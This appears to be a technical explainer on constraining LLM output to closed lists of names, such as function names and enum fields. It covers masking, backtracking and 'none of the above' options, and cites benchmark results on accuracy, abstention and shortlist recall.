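The theorem doesn't cover this mask, because the mask excludes some correct programs. Without the mask, Gemma 2 2B wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, and the mask's type checker would have rejected 982 of them. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of the problems without the mask and 72.3% with it. The researchers then tested a complete mask for TOML, a simple format for configuration files. This mask improved correctness by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter model.

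### Going back after a blocked token

*AdapTrack* can delete tokens the model has already written when the mask blocks the next one, much as a programmer would delete `matrix_` on finding that `matrix_rank` no longer exists. When the mask blocks `rank`, the program recalculates how likely the model should have been to begin with `matrix`, and the probability falls from 60.46% to 0.55%. It then keeps `matrix` with a probability of 0.55 / 60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise picks a different first token.

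In the small repository, the program finds that 95% of the probability after `get_user_by` is on forbidden continuations, so it lowers the probability of `_by` after `get_user` from 0.8 to 0.17 and recalculates the earlier step as well. It then returns `get_user` with a probability of 0.61, `get_order` with 0.27 and `get_user_by_email` with 0.11. These probabilities are close to those from true conditioning but not identical, because the program sometimes completes a listed name before it has found the forbidden branch. The proof in *AdapTrack* therefore covers only the names that the program has explored.

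The researchers tested the method on functions from version 1 of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. These functions still work in version 2, but under longer names that begin with `compat.v1`. One set of tasks was synthetic and covered 419 functions, with no hint of the version in the code. The other set came from 1,000 real files on GitHub. The table gives the share of calls each model got exactly right on the first attempt when only version 2 names were valid.

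| Model | Synthetic: no mask | Synthetic: mask | Synthetic: backtracking | GitHub: no mask | GitHub: mask | GitHub: backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 7.2% | 18.4% | 54.9% | 21.7% | 35.6% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 6.0% | 11.0% | 50.6% | 18.9% | 31.1% | 41.9% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 1.7% | 10.3% | 45.4% | 15.9% | 29.8% | 41.4% |
| CodeLlama Python 7B | 11.9% | 21.2% | 60.9% | 19.6% | 34.4% | 46.8% |

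Masking helped every model, as the theorem predicts, but backtracking helped much more. The models would often have produced the right name if they could have started over.

These tasks are close to a worst case, since every valid name begins differently from the older name that the model tends to produce. The gain from backtracking was smaller on a TypeScript translation of HumanEval, where Qwen2.5 Coder 7B solved 65.4% of the problems without a mask, 64.2% with one and 69.2% with backtracking.

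Backtracking needed about 60% more runs of the model than masking in the version 2 test, and about 20% more when the shorter version 1 names were valid. Going back at most two to eight tokens gave most of the benefit. But developers who rely on a provider's enum fields can't add backtracking themselves.

### Scoring or sampling whole names

With a short list, a program can calculate the probability of every complete name and compare them. For the small repository, this takes one run of the model for each of the eight positions in the prefix tree, and many of these runs can happen at the same time. The results exactly match the true conditioning column in the table above, as long as the program adds up the probabilities of the different ways of splitting each name into tokens. The amount of computation grows with the list, so this would be impractical for all of PyPI but reasonable for a shortlist.

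Lookup and retry also gives the same probabilities as true conditioning if the application repeats the same prompt and draws a new answer at random each time. The application discards `get_user_by_id` whenever it appears, which leaves the relative probabilities of the listed names unchanged. Retrying doesn't work if the application always takes the most probable token, because every retry returns `get_user_by_id` again.

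The distortion also disappears if every listed item has its own one-token label, because the model then chooses among all the items in a single step.

### Approximate corrections

Exact methods need a lot of computation when the model can produce many different forbidden outputs. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) compares masking with ASAp, an existing method that records each forbidden output, removes its probability from the model's distribution and restarts from the beginning. The paper's own method, AprAD, also removes that probability but usually keeps most of the text. It goes back a random distance, most often to a recent token that the model was uncertain about.

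The tests used BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks, and a checker that detects undefined names while the model writes. The table covers StarCoder2 15B on the 233 tasks for which at least one method changed an answer.

| Method | Correct programs | Programs without an undefined-name error | Extra runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 21.4% | 83.1% | none |
| Masking | 22.1% | 93.0% | 0.5% |
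| AprAD | 25.9% | 97.6% | 8% |
| ASAp | 26.1% | 97.6% | 56% |

Masking removed more than half of the undefined-name errors but fixed few programs. AprAD nearly matched ASAp's results with a fraction of the extra computation. Across the whole benchmark, however, AprAD raised the share of correct programs only from 30.6% to 31.6%, because the checker made no difference on most tasks.

The difference in computation was much larger when the researchers asked Mistral 7B to write texts without a particular vowel. ASAp needed an average of 321 runs of the model per token of output and often produced only a few words before reaching the limit, while AprAD needed 4.2. Masking needed no extra runs, but it led the model to start words it couldn't finish properly. In instructions for tying a tie without the letter "i", the masked model gave the measurements in "unches".

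### Whether a required format harms reasoning

The theorem of Nguyen and colleagues assumes that the reasoning before the answer is fixed, but a required format can change that reasoning or prevent it. Researchers have argued since 2024 about how much harm this does.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found large drops in accuracy in models that are now old. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in ordinary text, 74.7% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 49.3% when the prompt also specified a schema. GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode guarantees valid JSON but no particular fields. In a task about joining the last letters of words, it always put the answer before the reason, so the model had to answer without working anything out first.

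On classification tasks, however, which are closer to choosing a name from a list, JSON mode was competitive with ordinary text and sometimes better. It significantly improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's choices among 49 possible diseases. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers reduced mistakes in selecting one.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested whether the prompt or the mask causes the losses by giving models the same formatting instructions with and without a mask. The tests covered 72 combinations of six open models, three reasoning benchmarks and four formats. The format had a statistically significant effect in 39 combinations, and in 36 of those the effect appeared with the instructions alone. On average, the instructions lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points and the mask lowered it by a further 1.6. Three newer commercial models,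 including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost no accuracy or improved when they followed the instructions without a mask.

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) nevertheless found a large loss of accuracy in Claude Haiku 4.5. Its accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it had to reason inside JSON, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%. Fan's schema required much more than Lee and colleagues' did, including the known values, the approach and a check of each step. Much of Haiku's loss came from answers cut off by the token limit. But GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even when allowed four times as many tokens, so cut-off answers can't explain all of the harm. Fan concludes that a format lowers accuracy when the task is already close to the limit of what the model can do.

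Fan also cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found the format had no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. This fits Fan's results on easy problems, where the format made little difference to any of the four models.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the mask most directly. They kept the prompt and the expected format the same, and compared answers without a mask, with a mask that enforced only the format, and with a mask that also excluded impossible answers. One task was to join the last letters of four names, so the stricter mask required exactly four letters. Llama 3 8B was right 53.6% of the time without a mask, 53.6% with the format mask and 71.0% with the stricter one. For Qwen3.5 27B, the figures were 93.9%, 94.7% and 95.7%.

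The stricter mask mostly helped models write down answers they had already worked out. In one case, the reasoning correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but the model then wrote "oya". The mask prevented the model from stopping after three letters, so it added the missing "a". Restricting output to a list of function names can similarly correct a misspelled name, but not reasoning that led to the wrong function.

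Some of the other gains in this study depend on strict scoring. Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on school mathematics when the researchers asked for JSON without enforcing it, and 86.7% with the mask. The scoring program rejected any JSON inside a Markdown code block, and a less strict one could have recovered many of those answers without a mask. Even so, the matched comparisons show no sign that masking harms reasoning when the mask allows every acceptable answer.

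### Reasoning before the restricted field

The simplest way to avoid the harm is to let the model reason freely and restrict only the final answer. Lee and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the first, the model answered in ordinary text and then reformatted its answer in a second call, which significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations and reduced it in 2. In the second, the model used its reasoning mode before giving a single formatted answer, which improved accuracy in 43 combinations and reduced it in 11.

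A forced function call can remove the model's opportunity to reason before it answers. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of Fan's hard mathematics problems in ordinary text but only 10% when it had to answer through a function call, because it wrote the arguments without any visible reasoning. When the function call was optional, it usually answered in text and solved 57%. An application that uses an enum field in a forced call should therefore have the model reason first, either in a separate step or in a text field that comes before the enum field.

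Reasoning outside the JSON seems to work better than reasoning inside it, at least for small models. Nguyen and colleagues used masks in both cases and found that Qwen3 1.7B solved 63.4% of the school mathematics problems when it reasoned in a JSON field and 75.8% when it reasoned in ordinary text first. The difference was only two points for Qwen3.5 9B. Switching from free text to a masked answer within one response added fewer than 15 tokens, while a second call nearly doubled the number of tokens.

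Free reasoning can also reduce the distortion from shared beginnings. According to *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), the distortion at each step depends on α, the total probability the model gives to the allowed tokens. The distortion is ln(1/α) when measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. At `get_user_by`, α is 0.05 and the distortion is 3.0. If the model's reasoning raised α to 0.95, the distortion would be only 0.05, because the mask would block just 5% of the probability.

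A mask can lower accuracy when it allows different words from those the prompt asks for. Nguyen and colleagues prompted models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". A mask that allowed only those two words had almost no effect, since the models were already using them. Another mask allowed only ten substitutes, such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing", which the prompt didn't mention. With that mask, Qwen3.5 4B's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.8%, even though the researchers accepted any substitute with the right meaning.

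For the code-search assistant, this is a reason to put the four function names in the prompt before the model starts reasoning. Without them, the model might arrive at `get_user_by_id` in its reasoning and then assign it an even higher probability. The mask would then block that name in the final field, and `get_user_by_email` would probably replace it.

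## When the right answer is not on the list

Restricting output to a list guarantees a listed name, which helps only if the right name is on the list. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) reproduces a test request for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5 metres. The only available function computes body mass index from weight and height. A model that has to call a function can only call that one, perhaps entering the triangle's height as a person's height. The list may also be out of date or contain items that no one should use, or a search step may have removed the right item.

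### Forced choices

Suppose the code-search assistant receives 1,000 requests, and 80 of them have no matching function in the repository. If its enum field has no "none" option, the assistant must return a listed function for all 80, so those answers will be valid but wrong, however good the model is. If the model picks the right function for 95% of the other 920 requests, it makes 46 more errors, for a total of 126. A developer who tests the assistant only on requests that have a matching function will measure 95% accuracy, but its accuracy across all 1,000 requests is 87.4%.

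These errors are easy to miss because the output is still valid. If a developer asks how to delete an account and the list has no function for that, the model can't invent `delete_user`, which would fail, but it may answer with `get_user`, which runs. Calling `get_user` does little damage. A wrong call could do more harm in an example from *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), where a user wants a refund and the only available tool transfers money. OpenAI warns developers that a model always tries to follow the schema, which can cause hallucinations when the input is unrelated to the schema.

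A model's confidence doesn't reliably show when the right answer is missing from the list. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested three decision models, which return a probability for each listed choice instead of writing text. When every choice was wrong, the top choice still had an average probability of 0.49 to 0.71 in lists of passages and 0.74 to 0.87 in lists of tools or legal articles. The probabilities must add up to 1 across the list, so a high value means only that one item looks better than the others.

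### Adding a none option

A none option is an extra item that the model can choose when no other item on the list fits. For the small repository, the enum could contain the four function names and `no-match`. Python names can't contain hyphens, so `no-match` can't clash with a real function. The prompt should explain when to use the option, and the application has to handle it before looking up a function.

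A mask can make the `no-match` option hard to reach. Suppose a developer asks for a function that loads invoices, and the model would otherwise write `get_invoices`. It starts with `get`, and the mask then blocks `_invoices`, leaving only `_user` and `_order`. The model could have chosen `no-match` only at the first token. One-token labels avoid this problem. Reasoning before the restricted field also helps if it shows that nothing on the list fits.

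The wording of the "none" option also affects how often models choose it. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested several phrases on exam questions with the correct option removed. GPT-4o-mini chose the "none" option 37.6% of the time when the option was worded "Answer not found" and 47.6% when it was worded "None of the above". A small Llama model chose it 13.4% and 32.3% of the time, respectively.

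Sometimes a more specific alternative works better than a plain "none". In *Don't fight your LLM, redirect it*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a developer describes sending every file in a codebase to Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract its API definitions. The model also listed APIs that a file only tested or called, and it reported that a web page, `findOwners.html`, defined one. Many changes to the prompt didn't help. The developer then added an enum field that classified each result as `TEST`, `API_USAGE`, `API_DEFINITION`, `DOCUMENTATION` or `OTHER`. Discarding everything except `API_DEFINITION` immediately left exactly the right files.

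This is one developer's experience, without error counts or a controlled comparison. `TEST` and `API_USAGE` may have mattered more than `OTHER`, since they describe the false results more precisely. Similarly, it could help to require the code-search assistant to label each suggestion as "does the job" or "related but does something else". It could then mention `get_user` in answer to a question about deleting accounts without recommending it.

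### How often models choose it

Models often fail to choose the none option when it is right. Tam and colleagues replaced the correct answer to exam questions with "None of the above" and found that accuracy fell by roughly 30% to 50% across 28 models. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. The drop was smaller in mathematics, where a model can calculate the answer and check whether it is listed. Some of the decline may come from the questions, which GPT-4o selected as suitable for the change. Its choices matched human judgements on only 72.4% of a sample, so some questions may still have had a defensible answer among the options. The models tested are also old now.

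In Munot's tests of newer models, the models chose "none of the above" much less often when the wrong items were more plausible. When the list contained random items from other questions, the three decision models chose it 93% to 100% of the time. When the list contained passages that the dataset had paired with the question as distractors, they chose it 79% to 88% of the time. They chose it only 7% to 37% of the time in the hardest test, which gave the facts of a human rights case and ten articles of the European Convention, none of which the dataset marked as violated. These percentages exclude requests that a model refused to answer. GPT-6 Luna Decisions refused nearly half of the requests with random items.

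Liu and colleagues found the same contrast for tools. They gave five small open models a single unsuitable tool, which the models were free not to call. The models called a randomly chosen tool in at most 0.16% of cases, but called a tool whose parameters matched the details in the request in 10.5% to 41.9% of cases. For example, a user asked about a PlayStation game and the tool checked Nintendo Switch games, but both lookups need a title and a region. Adding up to four more matching parameters raised the highest rate to 90.4%. Replacing one matching parameter with an unrelated one reduced the calls by 58% for Qwen3-8B and 83% for another model, so the match itself caused many of the errors.

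In the small repository, a request to cancel order 512 could cause a similar error, with the model choosing `get_order` because it takes an order ID. A developer who tests the none option with unrelated requests, such as questions about the weather, will overestimate how reliably the model chooses it. Requests that a listed function almost satisfies are a better test.

More reasoning training may not help. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites the AbstentionBench evaluation, which found that training models to reason made them worse at declining unanswerable questions. This agrees with the increase in calls to missing tools that Yin and colleagues measured.

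### False "no match" answers

A model can also choose the none option when the right item is on the list. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) measured both kinds of error in sorting user requests by purpose. A hosted decision model chose the out-of-scope option for 58.5% of the requests that fitted no category and for 0.3% of those that fitted one. At these rates, the option would catch about 47 of the 80 impossible requests in the earlier example, leaving about 33 silent errors, and about 3 of the 920 answerable requests would get a false "no match". Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, chose the option for 88% of the out-of-scope requests, which would leave about 10 silent errors.

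Whether the option reduces the total number of errors depends on how often nothing fits. Let π be the share of requests with no right item, s the share of those for which the model chooses the none option, and f the share of the other requests for which it does so wrongly. If the model would otherwise have answered those other requests correctly, the option prevents more errors than it causes when

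πs > (1 − π)f

Suppose s is 80% and f is 2%. The table counts only the errors that involve the none option.

| Requests with no right item, out of 1,000 | Wrong names without the option | Wrong names with it | False "no match" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 16 | 18 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 20 |

In the second row, the option raises the number of errors from 10 to 22. It may still be worthwhile, because a false "no match" is visible and the developer can search by hand. If a silent error is c times as bad as a false "no match", the left side of the inequality becomes cπs, and the option is worthwhile in the second row once c reaches about 2.5.

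*It's All About the Confidence* (Santini, van Erp and Alam, 2026) reports this effect in entity linking, the task of matching names in a text to entries in a knowledge base, in this case Wikidata. When a single prompt let the models choose an entry or none, they tended to pick an existing entry. The paper compared this with first asking separately whether any entry matched. In one set of old newspapers, where 43% of the names had no entry, asking first improved the score in all four languages, for example from 48.8 to 55.6 out of 100 in German. In classical commentaries, where only 2.4% had no entry, asking first lowered the score in all three languages, for example from 63.5 to 57.0 in French, because it produced too many false "no match" answers. Results were mixed in two other collections, where 26% and 29% of the names had no entry.

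Training shifts the balance between the two errors but doesn't necessarily remove either. Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama model on questions with a none option. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when that option was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when another option was right. Developers can create such training data from ordinary labelled requests. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) pairs each request with a shortlist that omits its correct category, and trains the model to answer "out of scope". It creates one such example for every ordinary one. If only 2% of real requests are out of scope, a model trained on this even mix might choose that answer too often.

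An application can also reject choices whose probability is below a threshold. In the benchmark of decision models, the hosted model with a threshold but no out-of-scope option accepted 92% of in-scope requests and 31% of out-of-scope ones. Adding the option and choosing a new threshold reduced the out-of-scope rate to 19.5% and left the in-scope rate almost unchanged. With a threshold alone, two smaller models accepted at most 3% of out-of-scope requests but rejected more than a third of in-scope ones.

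### Outdated lists

When an outdated list still contains a deleted function, the error is easy to notice because the call fails. It is harder to notice when a new function is missing from the list. Without `get_user_by_phone`, for example, the model may give a developer who has a phone number `get_user_by_email`. Adding a none option only partly helps. The model can answer `no-match` because the function isn't on the list, even though it exists in the repository, and the developer may then write a second version of it.

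An outdated list can also distort an evaluation. Santini and colleagues inspected 100 answers that they had scored as wrong and found that 18 were right. In most of these 18 cases, the person or place was labeled as having no entry, but Wikidata had one and the system had found it. They attribute this to updates to the knowledge base and recommend recording which version the labels refer to. An application could also record the version of its list with every answer, so that a developer can tell whether the model or the list caused an error.

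The best protection is to generate the list from the system itself instead of maintaining a copy by hand. OpenAI recommends automated checks that flag edits to a schema or to the data structures behind it, or a build step that generates one from the other. That advice is about the structure of data, but it applies equally well to lists of values. Someone can still delete an item after the model chooses it, so the application should look the item up again just before using it.

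### Shortlists that omit the right item

A search that cuts a long list to a shortlist can drop the right item. dottxt gives the example of a catalogue with more than 10,000 product categories, which a retrieval step cuts to six. The mask then restricts the model to those six, so the model can't give the right category if the retrieval step dropped it.

Let R be the shortlist recall, which is the share of requests for which the right item is on the shortlist, and A the share of those for which the model then chooses it. When the item is missing, the model has no chance, so

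overall accuracy = R × A

If the list includes the right item for 95% of requests (a recall of 95%) and the model then chooses it 90% of the time, the application is right 85.5% of the time. A perfect model would raise this only to 95%. Similarly, an application using the retriever that found the right web API endpoint for 95.2% of requests could be right at most 95.2% of the time. If an application narrows the list twice, for example by department and then by keyword, its overall recall is the product of the recalls of the two steps.

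In *Select, Don't Train*, Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026) measured the two factors separately in entity linking. They used three search methods to produce shortlists of up to 16 Wikipedia or Wikidata entries and had the same models choose from each. The table shows GPT-5.4-mini's averages over nine datasets. The last column is the overall score divided by the recall, which only approximates A.

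| Search method | Right entry on the shortlist | Overall score | Implied accuracy of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's own search | 93.3% | 82.2 | 88% |
| Keyword search of a curated list | 90.4% | 86.3 | 95% |
| Trained search model | 95.1% | 88.5 | 93% |

Wikipedia's search had higher recall than the keyword search but a lower overall score. Polat and colleagues suggest this is because its candidates were less informative, including pages that only list the meanings of a word. R and A therefore aren't independent, and a change that raises recall can make the right candidate harder to choose. For a mention of the 1996 Asian Cup, the trained search model found the right entry but also several similar ones, and GPT-5.4-mini chose the general page about the tournament.

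Adding candidates to the shortlist helps most when the list is short. The keyword search had a recall of 65.7% with one candidate, 87.2% with eight and 90.4% with 16. Going from eight to 16 therefore added about three percentage points, but it added 11 on a dataset of entities that share a name with something more famous.

The models could also answer "None of the candidates". With the keyword search, the right entry was missing from the candidates in 9.6% of cases. GPT-5.4-mini identified about 45% of these cases, and about 75% of its "none" answers were correct. With the trained search model, the right entry was missing in only 4.9% of cases, and the share of "none" answers that were correct fell to 59%, as expected when there are fewer such cases to find. Across all models and search methods, the share of these cases that a model identified ranged from 8% to 56%.

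Even an imperfect "none" option is useful, because the application can respond by searching again with different keywords or a longer shortlist. At GPT-5.4-mini's rates with the keyword search, the shortlist would lack the right entry in 96 of 1,000 requests. About 43 of those would trigger a second search, and the other 53 would produce a wrong link that looks like any other link.

### Items that should not be chosen

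A list of everything that exists may contain items that pass a check for existence but that the application should never use. A package registry can include malware, as the earlier slopsquatting cases show. A repository may contain deprecated functions, and a customer database contains closed accounts, test records and other customers' accounts.

A mask can even lead the model to a valid but wrong item. Suppose the repository contained an insecure old function called `get_user_by_id_v1`. If the model generated `get_user_by_id`, the mask would force it to continue with `_v1`. The model would then recommend a function that the maintainers want to retire, whereas without the mask it would have invented a name and caused an error.

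The closed vocabulary should therefore contain only the items that the application may use for the current request, which are often far fewer than all the valid items. For packages, this could be a company's approved list. For accounts, it could be those the current employee has permission to open, so that the model can't select any others. The database should still check permissions, because a list in a schema can be wrong. Removing items can also leave a request with no right answer. If the only suitable package is awaiting approval, an application without a "none" option will recommend an unsuitable one.

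### When to leave the field open

Some fields, such as the name of a new function, shouldn't have a closed list, because the right answer may not be on it. An open field also suits discovery, as when an engineer asks what circuit-design software exists, including products that a platform doesn't list.

Unlisted answers can also show what a list lacks. *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation* (2026) describes models trained to assign topics from a fixed set of labels, without a mask. The largest model gave an unlisted label for 100 of 39,172 examples (0.26%). It used 29 different unlisted labels, most of them plausible, such as `shipping-issue` and `return-issue`. The paper treats them as errors because they aren't in the fixed set. But a frequent unlisted label might suggest to someone who maintains the list that a category is missing, or that an existing one has another name.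 An enum field would have replaced all 100 with listed labels, leaving no record that the model would have answered differently.

An application can keep some of this information without giving up enforcement. dottxt's *Enum with fallback* describes a schema for sorting support tickets into categories such as billing and shipping. If none fits, the model chooses `other` and must describe the issue in a short text field. Staff can review these descriptions and add the common ones to the list. However, the model writes no description when it chooses a poor match instead of `other`. At the hosted decision model's rates, about 47 of the 80 requests that fit no category would get a description.

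To catch more of them, the application can log an unrestricted answer to every request, either by making a separate call without the enum field or by adding a text field before the enum field where the model writes the name it would ideally use. For the question about deleting accounts, the log might contain `delete_user` next to the enum value `get_user`. If twenty developers ask for `delete_user` in a month, the repository probably needs that function. The logged name may be invented, so only people should read it, and no program should run it. Developers who run their own models can also log how much probability the mask blocks at each step, which requires no extra calls.

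Logging only a small sample would save money but could miss rare gaps in the list. In the topic study, a random 1% sample of the examples would have contained, on average, one of the 100 unlisted labels.
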